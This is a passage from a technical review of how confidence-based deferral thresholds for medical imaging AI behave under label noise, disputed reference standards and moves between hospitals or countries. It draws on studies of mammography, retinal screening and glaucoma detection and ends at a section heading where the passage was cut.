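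A model can contain useful information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma-27b to classify the same kind of colon tissue patches that Bernhardt and colleagues had used. Asking the model once for its confidence produced scores that separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Asking for its three most likely answers with probabilities worked somewhat better. The best measure was how evenly the model spread its internal probabilities when it began its answer. Compared with random deferral, that measure improved the trade-off between accuracy and coverage almost four times as much as the stated probabilities did. Using it requires access to internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not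 provide.

The wording of the prompt also changed the answers. Accuracy was 13 to 15 percentage points lower when the prompt asked for probabilities for all nine tissue types and forbade any commentary, reasoning or chosen answer than when it asked for three. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the ban. A hospital that rewords its prompt to get a neater confidence score may therefore change e as well as R and F, and would need to validate its threshold again.

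Training can directly improve a model's stated confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in the reports it wrote, which cut the calibration error from 0.310 to 0.034. Reports with higher confidence were also better on average. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to match its confidence to how often it answered correctly, including when they replaced the image with a black one. On new questions from the benchmark used in training, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.63 to 0.93, high enough for a deferral rule to be useful. On a second benchmark, not used in training, the AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.64. On a third, much harder benchmark, where the model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, the AUC stayed at about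 0.51.

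## Wrong and disputed labels

Changing the source of the labels can change an AI's measured performance even when its outputs stay the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. At the same thresholds, its sensitivity was 0.541 against one reference standard and 0.913 against another.

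The lower figure counts every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The British programme invites women every three years, so these include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round. The higher figure counts only cancers found at the original screening. The numbers of flagged cancers in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

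| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screening rounds | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next round | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
| All within 39 months | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

The 0.913 figure could mislead someone choosing a threshold because human readers determined which cancers count. If they overlooked a cancer, missing it does not lower the AI's measured sensitivity, and flagging it counts as a false alarm. There were 282 such false alarms. Raising the cut-off until they disappeared would appear to improve specificity with no loss of sensitivity.

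The 0.541 figure has a different problem, which is that some of the later cancers were probably too small to see on the mammogram or had not yet formed. To reach a sensitivity of 0.8, the AI would have to flag 519 more women with cancer, and at most 76 of them could have cancers that the original screening found. The cut-off would have to be low enough to flag hundreds of women whose cancers appeared months or years later, and it would then also flag many healthy women.

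A flag can also count as a hit without pointing to the tumour. The AI marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked pairs of readers to settle disputed cases from two London centres. Before the pairs met, the AI or a human reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers. The pairs' decisions reduced this to 8.8%, so most of the flags would not have led to further tests.

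A clinic that wants to adjust its threshold within weeks can use only the narrower standard. Kelly and colleagues had the same limit when they ran the system alongside live screening in London with three months of follow-up. Data from longer follow-up can also miss cancers. Local databases lacked some interval cancers, so the team added known cases until each service's rate matched the rate in national records. A hospital that relied on its own database would label some women with cancer as healthy.

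### Slips, shared mistakes and split opinions

The two standards in the Google study can both be correct, because each is used to answer a different question. Labels can also be wrong, and their effect on a threshold then depends on how the mistakes arise.

Random labeling errors, such as clicking the wrong box, are equally likely on every image. Systematic errors have a recurring cause, such as a speck of dust on a camera lens that graders mistake for a sign of disease. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, note that errors can depend on the class, because people confuse similar classes, or on the image, because poor images are harder to label. Experts sometimes disagree because the image is ambiguous. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes this disagreement from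 label noise, because a search for wrong labels assumes that every image has one right label.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) puts radiologists' everyday error rate at 3–5% and their disagreement rate at nearly 25% for some tasks. Labels that software extracts from written reports can be about as accurate as a radiologist's. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, three radiologists relabelled 1,344 chest X-rays, and the software's labels matched their majority verdict on 96.95% of them. Manually correcting the software's labels against the reports raised the match to 98.36%.

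The amount of label noise can differ between hospitals. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares two labelling programs and reports a disagreement rate for enlarged hearts of 13.7% in a collection from US veterans' hospitals and 39.1% in another collection.

People and AI both score lower on images whose labels are disputed. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, grouped skin cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. The AI's accuracy fell from 82% when the panel was unanimous to 63% when all three members disagreed, and the accuracy of the dermatologists it was compared with fell from 92% to 62%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference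 answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. It is sensible for an AI to report low confidence on such images, even if its answer happens to match the label.

### What changed when experts looked again

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy identified by that consensus. Their majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%) and wrongly labelled 10 of the other 1,603 photographs as cases. The vote was wrong on less than 2% of all photographs, but most of its errors were missed cases.

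Some disagreements had systematic causes. Dust and lens artefacts recurred across many photographs and can look like the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early retinopathy. Other disagreements came from vague boundaries between grades, and the specialists resolved many of these only after agreeing on more precise definitions.

The team then measured three versions of its AI against both sets of labels. The table gives the AUC for moderate or worse disease.

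| | Majority vote | Consensus after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Better labels lowered the scores of the two weaker models but did not change the best model's score. The majority vote had inflated the weaker models' scores, perhaps because those models missed the same faint signs as the graders, and so it understated how much the AI had improved.

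But more expert opinions do not always bring the labels closer to the truth. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on a public collection of skin-lesion images. All five misclassified the same 823 images, when chance would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the labels 29.6% of the time on the misclassified images and 66.2% of the time on the others.

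The team traced the source of 254 labels on difficult images and found that laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of them, so the labels were probably not the problem. Relabelling the images by eye would probably have introduced errors. Of the 58 difficult images labelled as melanoma, the dermatologists' majority verdict was melanoma for only 31 and a harmless mole for 18.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found the opposite in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs that people have relabelled twice. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. When every model gets an image wrong, the label may be wrong or the image may be hard to classify, and which is more likely depends on where the labels came from.

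### How 3% of wrong labels can lead to 87% deferral

A few per cent of wrong labels can badly distort measured error recall, because the AI's own errors may be just as rare. Suppose an AI answers yes or no on 10,000 images and gets 500 wrong, all among its 1,000 least confident answers. Deferring those 1,000 images would catch every error.

Now suppose 3% of the labels are wrong at random. Of the 500 wrong answers, 15 match a wrong label and count as right, which leaves 485. Of the 9,500 right answers, 285 contradict a wrong label and count as wrong. The test set therefore shows 770 errors.

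The 1,000 least confident answers contain 500 of these apparent errors: the 485 real ones and 15 right answers with wrong labels. The other 270 are scattered among the 9,000 confident answers, and all are label errors. Deferring 1,000 images therefore catches 500 of 770 apparent errors, or 65%. To reach 95%, the hospital must catch 232 of the scattered errors. Since the scattered errors make up 3% of the confident answers, it must defer about 7,700 more images. This raises the deferral rate from 10% to 87% without correcting any more of the AI's mistakes.

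For any test set with two possible answers, let η be the share of labels that are wrong at random, e the AI's true error rate, R its true error recall and D the deferral rate. Then

apparent error recall = [(1 − 2η)eR + ηD] / [(1 − 2η)e + η]

This is a weighted average of the true error recall and the deferral rate, with weights of 61% and 39% in the example. Confidence scores can't be used to find random label errors, so the rule catches them only in proportion to the number of images it defers. The distortion is worse when the AI is more accurate. If it erred on 1% of images instead of 5%, the weight on the deferral rate would rise from 39% to 76%.

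Wrong labels also inflate the measured selective risk. The 9,000 confident answers are all correct but appear to have an error rate of 3%, so a hospital that required at most 1% would find no threshold that met its requirement.

Real label errors are rarely spread this evenly. Each case in the table has 300 wrong labels, and only their distribution across the images differs. "Hard images" are the 1,000 on which the AI is least confident.

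| Where the wrong labels fall | True errors | Apparent errors | True recall with 1,000 deferred | Apparent recall with 1,000 deferred | Deferral rate for 95% apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all images | 500 | 770 | 100% | 65% | 87% |
| 200 on hard images, 100 elsewhere | 500 | 600 | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| All on hard images | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 10% or less |
| On confident answers that repeat the labellers' mistake | 800 | 500 | 63% | 100% | 10% or less |

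When all the wrong labels fall on hard images, they hide 150 real errors and create 150 false ones. These cancel out, so the threshold is still correct. But only 100 wrong labels among the confident answers are enough to raise the deferral rate to 73%.

In the last row, the AI has learned from the same people who labelled the test set. If they mistook dust for disease, the AI does too, with high confidence. Its 300 extra errors match the wrong labels, so they are scored as correct. Deferring 1,000 images then catches 500 of the 800 errors, but according to the test labels it catches all of them.

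The last two rows look the same in both the AI's scores and the labels, so a hospital cannot tell from these whether it has caught all the errors or fewer than two-thirds.

Both patterns occur in practice. In the study by Cino and colleagues, dermatologists agreed with one another less on the images that the networks got wrong, so labels based on visual opinion would probably be worst for those images. Models can also learn labelling mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that on mislabelled test images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

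### Reviewing the images on which the AI and the label disagree

One remedy is to have experts re-examine the images on which the AI confidently contradicts the label. This works very well when the label errors are random. In the example, 270 reviews would correct every wrong label among the confident answers, and the hospital could see that deferring 1,000 images is enough.

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to decide which labels to review first. Each image's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the current label, minus the entropy of the model's probabilities. If the label is "healthy", a disease probability of 0.97 gives a score of about 3.4, and a probability of 0.5 gives zero. Clear contradictions therefore come first, and borderline images, which may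 need several opinions, come later. In a simulation with 26,600 chest X-rays, this method needed a third as many new labels as random selection to raise the share of correct labels from 87.3% to 90%.

Reviewers must be free to decide that the original label is correct. Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag possible label errors across ten common test sets, and people confirmed only 51% of them.

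This kind of review cannot find mistakes that the AI shares with the labellers. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sets of everyday photographs in which 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong. Early in training, the share of labels a network disagreed with was close to the share that were wrong. By the end, the network had memorised the wrong labels and disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels. A hospital should therefore at least avoid checking labels with a model trained on them.

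Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the result in the AI's favour. Reviewers can reclassify apparent errors as correct, but they never check the apparently correct answers, so measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the 770 apparent errors would reclassify about 385 as correct, lowering the measured error rate from 7.7% to 3.9%, below the true rate of 5%. Perfect reviewers would still miss every mistake that the AI and the labels share, which means 15 errors in the random example and 300 in the last row of the table.

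Laboratories that evaluate blood tests and swabs call this practice discrepant resolution. An appendix to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* covers its problems. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, retesting only the samples on which two methods disagreed raised the sensitivity of a test for one respiratory bacterium from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the sounder approach of investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings while keeping the original performance figures.

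The hospital can also remove the bias by having readers who see neither answer review a random sample of the images on which the AI and the label agree. With 300 shared mistakes among 9,000 confident answers, a sample of 600 would contain about 20. Scaling that up to all 9,000 gives an estimate of 300 shared mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 185 to 460, which is enough to show that the apparent recall of 100% is false. The check fails if the new readers repeat the labellers' mistake, so a biopsy or later diagnosis is better evidence than another reading of the same image.

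### Several labels, noise estimates and cleaned subsets

Collecting several labels per image works best when labeling errors are rare and independent. If three people label each image and each is wrong 3% of the time, the majority label is wrong on only 0.26% of images. Deferring 1,000 images in the example would then catch 95% of apparent errors instead of 65%. The extra labels would require 20,000 more readings.

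Voting helps less where individual mistakes are common. The retina specialists' majority vote still missed 11.9% of cases, close to the 13% expected from their individual miss rates if they erred independently. They found the rest only by discussing the cases. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), pooling three dermatologists' opinions raised a measure of reproducibility from 0.62 to 0.73, but considerable disagreement remained.

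A majority vote also discards the disagreement between readers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested the effect of this on skin images, each labeled by nine simulated dermatologists. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels, left one network with a calibration error of 18.7%, and a method that accounted for ambiguity halved that error. If a hospital keeps the individual votes, it can report error recall separately for unanimous and split cases. A split case arguably should go to a human reader whether or not the AI's answer matches the majority label.

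An estimate of the noise rate is cheaper, because it can correct the totals without identifying which labels are wrong. If a group of n images contains a apparent errors, and a share η of labels is wrong at random, the expected number of true errors is

(a − ηn) / (1 − 2η)

This correctly gives (500 − 30)/0.94 = 500 errors for the 1,000 deferred images and (270 − 270)/0.94 = 0 for the other 9,000. But the result is very sensitive to η. A hospital that assumed 2% instead of 3% would calculate 94 undeferred errors and an error recall of 84%. Estimating a 3% noise rate to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 images with reliable second labels, nearly half of the test set.

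Automatic estimates of how many labels are wrong tend to be too low. Li and colleagues developed a method that still detects many wrong labels after a network has memorised them, but for one network on ten classes of photographs, its estimates were between 54% and 96% of the true rate. Most of the errors it missed were between classes that are easy to confuse. The formula also fails when label errors cluster. If all 300 fall on the hard images, subtracting an average noise rate of 3% gives minus 287 errors among the confident answers. The hospital can at least tell from this impossible result that its assumption is wrong.

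The most dependable remedy is often to clean the labels of a random subset thoroughly and report error recall on that subset alone. If three experts each read 1,000 images and discuss every disagreement, the hospital needs about 3,000 readings plus the discussions and can expect to find 50 true errors. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate of error recall, but cleaning the labels removes a distortion that would remain if the hospital just added more images with noisy labels. Including extra low-confidence images finds errors faster, but the hospital then needs to weight those images back to their original share when it estimates recall.

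The subset must keep the images whose labels experts cannot agree on. Suppose experts disagree on 400 of the 1,000 hard images, which contain 200 of the AI's errors, and the hospital leaves these 400 out. Deferring the other 600 hard images then catches every error in the remaining 9,600. The hospital would report an error rate of 3.1% and plan to defer 6.3% of images. But the clinic will still receive images like the ones left out, so the same threshold will defer 10% there.

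## Retinal screening models moved between countries

Even with reliable labels, a deferral rule that works in one country can fail in another. Researchers have tested this on diabetic retinopathy, for which there are public collections of graded photographs from several countries. Graders score each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). In most studies, the model predicts only whether a photograph shows referable disease, which is grade 2 (moderate) or above.

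*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017) was an early test of deferral on photographs from the same source as the training data. Deferring the most uncertain 20% left an accuracy of at least 90% on the rest, compared with about 87% when the deferred photographs were chosen at random.

### The RETINA benchmark

Band and colleagues built the RETINA benchmark to test whether such gains hold when the data change. For the change of country, they trained models on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection, and tested them on 2,929 from APTOS, a collection taken in India with different cameras. The benchmark also includes the severity shift described earlier, from milder to severe disease.

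The models performed fairly well under the severity shift. Accuracy on the photographs they did not defer rose steadily as the deferral rate increased. A network using Monte Carlo dropout made no errors on the rest once it had deferred about half of the photographs, while a plain network had to defer about 70%. Every photograph in this test shows disease, so every error is a missed case. The plain network made many of its errors with high confidence.

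The change of country did not appear to hurt classification. The plain network's AUC rose from 0.874 on the US photographs to 0.922 on the Indian ones. Nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian photographs, while only the dropout networks had met it on the US ones. But deferral depends on the order of the confidence scores, which the AUC does not measure. The table gives error recall at deferral rates of 50% and 70%, calculated from the published accuracies. Random deferral would catch the same percentages of errors.

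| | US, 50% deferred | US, 70% deferred | India, 50% deferred | India, 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82% | 91% | 55% | 68% |
| Dropout ensemble | 87% | 94% | 52% | 70% |
| Variational ensemble | 81% | 92% | 76% | 86% |

On the Indian photographs, the plain network and the dropout ensemble did about as well as random deferral. The variational ensemble, whose networks learn a range of plausible values for each weight rather than one, still did better than random. A hospital choosing from the US results would have picked the dropout ensemble, which was the most accurate at every deferral rate shown. The variational method is not a safe general choice either, because it did worse than the plain network under the severity shift.

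### How deferring more images can make the results worse

On the Indian photographs, the plain network's accuracy was 86.2% with no deferral, 87.6% with half of the photographs deferred and 85.4% with 70% deferred. Its AUC on the remaining photographs fell from 0.922 to 0.801 and then 0.554. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, repeated the test with their own models. They also found only a slight dip in accuracy, but a sharp drop in AUC at a deferral rate of around 60%.

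They traced the drop to confident false positives. On the Indian photographs, most missed cases had low confidence, so the rule deferred them early. But many false positives had high confidence, some higher than any correct "no disease" answer.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, with accuracies close to the plain network's, shows how this causes a sudden drop. The AUCs are calculated assuming that scores are in random order within each group of similar confidence.

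| Deferred | Correct "no disease" | Correct "disease" | False positives | Missed cases | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 510 | 350 | 90 | 50 | 86% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 150 | 290 | 60 | 0 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0 | 255 | 45 | 0 | 85% | 0.50 |

Raising the deferral rate from 50% to 70% sends another 200 photographs to human readers, and the AI was right about 185 of them. Those 185 include all the remaining photographs it had correctly labeled "no disease". The only healthy eyes left for the AI are false positives, which score as high as the diseased eyes, so the AUC falls to the level of chance. Accuracy barely changes because most of the remaining photographs show disease.

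The remaining errors in this example lead to needless eye examinations, which do less harm than missed disease, and a clinic that defers 70% of its photographs gains little from the AI. But a cautious clinic might well start with a high deferral rate, assuming it is safer, and here deferring more photographs adds reading work and makes the AI's remaining answers slightly less accurate.

### What the remedies recovered

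Srivastava and colleagues first tried standard ways of making models more robust. Extra pretraining on unlabelled retinal photographs, Monte Carlo dropout, and the two combined all failed to prevent the drop. Two other methods, each added to a network pretrained on everyday photographs, prevented it.

Split referral ranks the "disease" and "no disease" answers separately and defers the same share of each. At a deferral rate of 70%, it would keep 132 "disease" answers and 168 "no disease" answers from the invented set, and about 93% of these would be right, instead of 85%. The method needs no labels or retraining, but it works only if the more confident answers of each kind are still right more often than the less confident ones.

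Domain-adversarial training teaches a network from labelled US photographs and unlabelled Indian ones, and penalises any internal features that reveal which collection a photograph came from. This makes the network less likely to rely on differences in contrast or resolution between the collections. A developer would have to retrain the network for each new clinic.

Srivastava and colleagues averaged performance over all deferral rates. On the Indian photographs, split referral raised the average AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 and average accuracy from 92% to 94%. Adversarial training raised them to 0.98 and 96%. When the team moved a model between two collections of chest X-rays, average balanced accuracy rose from 75% to 84% with split referral and 85% with adversarial training. Combining adversarial training with extra weight for the US photographs that most resembled Indian ones gave an average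 AUC of 0.91 on the Indian photographs, lower than with adversarial training alone.

### The RETFound study

RETFound is a foundation model, a large network that learned general features from many retinal photographs without diagnostic labels. In a July 2026 study, Mardhani left RETFound unchanged and used it to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers, then trained small final layers, called heads, to detect referable disease from these numbers. The table shows how many cases the heads missed before and after deferring about 20% of photographs.

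| Head trained on | Tested on | Missed before deferral | Missed after deferral | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | APTOS | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| DDR | DDR | 129 | 72 | 44% |
| APTOS | DDR | 616 | 519 | 16% |

Only the last row tests a transfer to new data. The 44% in the second row comes from a different type of head, trained on some DDR photographs and tested on others, so it shows how well deferral can work on a harder collection without a transfer.

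The 100% in the first row is based on three cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 29% to 100%. The counts also come from the validation photographs, which Mardhani apparently used to select the most sensitive version of each head, so the results on familiar data probably make the heads look somewhat better than they are.

The transfer result is much less likely to be due to sampling chance. Deferring 20% at random would have caught about 123 of the 616 missed cases, but the uncertainty rule caught 97, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce.

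The rule did worse than random because it deferred the wrong kind of answer. Based on the published rates, it deferred 45% of the transferred head's "disease" answers but only 14% of its "no disease" answers, which included all the missed cases. It caught 57% of the false positives but only 16% of the missed cases, a difference that the overall error recall of 23% does not show. The confident errors here were missed cases, whereas in the RETINA benchmark's country shift they were false positives. A clinic that uses a model from another country therefore cannot assume that the errors left after deferral will be false positives, the less harmful kind.

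Split referral would not have fixed this system. The rule caught 16% of the missed cases while deferring 14% of the "no disease" answers, so confidence barely distinguished missed cases from correct answers within that group. Deferring 20% of the group would probably have caught about 22% of the missed cases. Changing the disease cut-off did not help either. At a cut-off of 0.01, the head missed only 10 cases but flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 photographs without referable disease.

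This is one study by a single author, and it tested the transfer of only one type of head. That head was supposed to become less certain about photographs unlike its training data, which makes its failure more striking, but other heads might have transferred better. RETFound's features were still useful on the new photographs, because heads trained on 8,765 labelled DDR photographs reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88. Most clinics could not provide nearly that many labelled photographs.

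A smaller move can reduce accuracy much less, depending on the condition being detected. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used a related model, RETFound-Green, on photographs from three eye centres in São Paulo. Classifiers trained on images from a Canon camera detected retinopathy just as well on images from a Nikon camera, with AUCs of 0.940 and 0.946, but the AUC for retinal haemorrhage fell from 0.804 to 0.569.

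The result for grading the severity of retinopathy depended on the classifier. Agreement with the specialists (1 is perfect) fell from 0.692 to 0.527 for the classifier that had scored best on the Canon images, but rose from 0.662 to 0.716 for another. Tang did not test thresholds, so even the stable AUC for retinopathy does not show that a clinic could have kept its old threshold.

Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) did test this in *ORDER-DR*, applying thresholds chosen on Indian photographs to Messidor-2, a French collection. They had chosen one disease cut-off to give at least 95% sensitivity and another to give at least 99%. Sensitivity was 94.2% and 98.7% on other Indian photographs, but 42.7% and 67.9% on the French ones. Aiming for the higher sensitivity on Indian photographs therefore did not leave enough of a safety margin for use on the French ones.

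### Resetting the threshold with local labels

A clinic that can label some of its own photographs can use them to choose a new threshold. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (November 2026) measured how much this helps for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, though they studied disease cut-offs rather than deferral rules. They trained five standard networks on each of three public collections and tested each network on the other two. The average AUC fell from 0.913 within the same collection to 0.702 on the others.

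They then used 10% of the new collection (48 to 70 labelled photographs) to choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and tested it on the other 90%.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home collection, original cut-off | 83% | 87% | 85% |
| New collection, original cut-off | 73% | 51% | 62% |
| New collection, reset cut-off | 61% | 67% | 64% |

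The local labels corrected the worst cut-offs. For example, networks moved from the ACRIMA collection to RIM-ONE DL had classified most photographs as glaucoma. Resetting the cut-off raised specificity from 19% to 60%, although sensitivity fell from 92% to 61%. Results also varied much less between training runs, because the cut-off no longer depended on a small sample of photographs from the original collection.

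However, the average gain in balanced accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. More labels hardly helped: balanced accuracy was 63.4% with 5% of the new collection labelled and 64.5% with 30%. The networks' ability to separate glaucoma from healthy eyes had become the limit. If the scores of diseased and healthy eyes follow normal curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any cut-off can achieve is

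Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.70, this gives about 65%, so the reset cut-offs were already close to the maximum. A screening programme would probably aim for high sensitivity instead, which Rahman and colleagues recommend but did not test. Under the same assumption, a sensitivity of 90% would leave a specificity of only about 30%.

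On a fourth collection, G1020, the AUC was about 0.5 and resetting the cut-off did not help. Networks trained on G1020 itself also did little better than chance, so distribution shift may not be the reason. The labels may depend on information that the photographs never contained or that the team's cropping removed.

A clinic can still detect that a model has failed by using a small local sample. At the original cut-offs, the networks were right on only 59% of photographs from new collections, so they would misclassify about 24 of 60 labelled photographs. A sample of that size is too small to set a precise deferral threshold, but large enough to show that the error rate is far above the 14% measured on the original data.

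Resetting the cut-off is much more useful when the scores still rank patients in the right order. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested RetCAD, a commercial system, at a German diabetes centre. RetCAD scores retinopathy from 0 to 5 and had an AUC of 0.915 there. The manufacturer's cut-off of 2 missed almost 30% of patients with moderate or worse disease, so the team tried two lower cut-offs.

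| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred, out of 1,716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 369 |
| 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 564 |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 766 |

Changing the cut-off from the manufacturer's setting to 1.02 added 195 referrals and detected about 44 more patients with moderate or worse disease, or one for every four or five extra referrals. Lowering it from 1.02 to 0.1 added another 202 referrals and detected about 18 more patients, or one for every eleven extra referrals. The team chose and tested the cut-offs on the same patients, so they might not work quite as well on new patients.

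Further changes near the lowest cut-off would need care because about two-thirds of the eyes scored between 0 and 0.1. A slightly lower cut-off, or a new camera that raised every score slightly, could greatly increase the number of referrals.

Some of the workload does not depend on the cut-off. The clinic photographed patients without drops to widen their pupils and could not get any image for 98 of them. A second commercial system, IDx-DR, rejected the images of another 438 patients as unreadable. Referring all patients without a result to an eye doctor, along with those IDx-DR flagged, would have meant 900 referrals. Testing the system only on good photographs would not have revealed these extra referrals.

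### Preparing a model before it moves

A clinic can get local labels only after it has started to collect images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers can prepare a model's probabilities for a shift in advance. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, one of which was to grade retinopathy in Indian and French photographs after training on US ones.

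For single networks, the most consistent method was temperature scaling with some images unrelated to medicine added to the calibration set. These were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, each labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. Adding them makes the calibrated network less confident about unfamiliar images. The method improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks but often worsened it on the original data, including in the retinal task.

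For ensembles, however, adding textures often made calibration worse, and calibrating each network before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average. Networks built on foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever method the team used.

Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration, but better calibration does not always improve deferral. For example, if there are two possible answers and the temperature is doubled, a clinic with a 90% confidence threshold would accept only answers that previously had at least 98.8% confidence. In the invented set of photographs above, this could move the clinic from the 50% row to the 70% row, which requires 200 more readings and gives slightly lower accuracy on the rest.

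In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain what a better deferral rule would need. They compare each rule with a perfect one, which defers every wrong answer before any right one. If a model is right on 86% of images, the perfect rule reaches 100% accuracy by deferring the other 14%. With half the images deferred, the plain network in the RETINA benchmark fell 4.1 percentage points short of the perfect rule on US photographs and 12.4 points short on Indian ones.

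Part of such a gap arises when the model ranks wrong answers above right ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that reducing this part requires methods that reorder the images instead of rescaling their scores, for example by using more of the network's internal features. They treat distribution shift as a separate source of loss that requires different training.

Srivastava and colleagues' results support this distinction. Split referral greatly improved deferral on the Indian photographs without changing the probabilities, so the calibration error stayed at 0.104. Weighting the training photographs by their similarity to Indian ones lowered the calibration error to 0.089, but the average AUC over all deferral rates fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

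Changes to training can improve how the model orders the photographs. When Rahman and colleagues varied the colours of the training photographs more widely, the average AUC on new glaucoma collections rose from 0.702 to 0.754. Adjusting each photograph's colours to match the training collection worked equally well, but training on two collections together did not help on the third. The wider colour variation also raised balanced accuracy at the original cut-offs from 62% to 67%. This was a larger gain than resetting the cut-off had given, and it required no local labels. But sensitivity fell from 73% to 61%, so a clinic that needed to catch most cases would still have to choose a new cut-off using its own labelled photographs.

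## Google's mammography system in London

In cancer screening, a badly placed threshold may need correcting before local labels are available. In the winter of 2023–24, a research team reset the threshold of Google's mammography AI at two London screening services after about two weeks, before most diagnoses were known. Kelly and colleagues describe the reset in their March 2026 paper, in which the AI's sensitivity differed greatly between two reference standards.

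### How a call-back opinion creates human work

In the British programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for further tests. Some cases then go to arbitration, and the two London services had different rules for choosing them. Service 1 arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers marked for call-back went straight to an assessment clinic. Service 2 arbitrated every case that either reader had marked for call-back, including those that both had marked.

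Google's AI replaces the second reader. The first reader still examines every mammogram, so the AI never clears a woman on its own. If neither marks her for call-back, the case ends after one human reading. If only the AI marks her, both services send the case to arbitration, so lowering the AI's threshold creates more human work.

Let h be the share of women the first reader marks for call-back, a the share the AI marks, and b the share both mark. The arbitration rate is then

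h + a − 2b at service 1, and h + a − b at service 2.

When the threshold falls, most of the additional women the AI marks have no cancer, and their mammograms look normal to the first reader. They increase a but hardly change b, so each extra percentage point in the AI's screening recall rate adds almost one percentage point to the arbitration rate.

How much arbitration increases also depends on how often the replaced human reader caused it. Warren and colleagues tested the AI as second reader on past mammograms from 45,602 women at the two services. With the AI in that role, arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at service 1, but only from 11.3% to 13.8% at service 2. Across the study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases were in women without cancer.

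### Thresholds from 2016, mammograms from 2023

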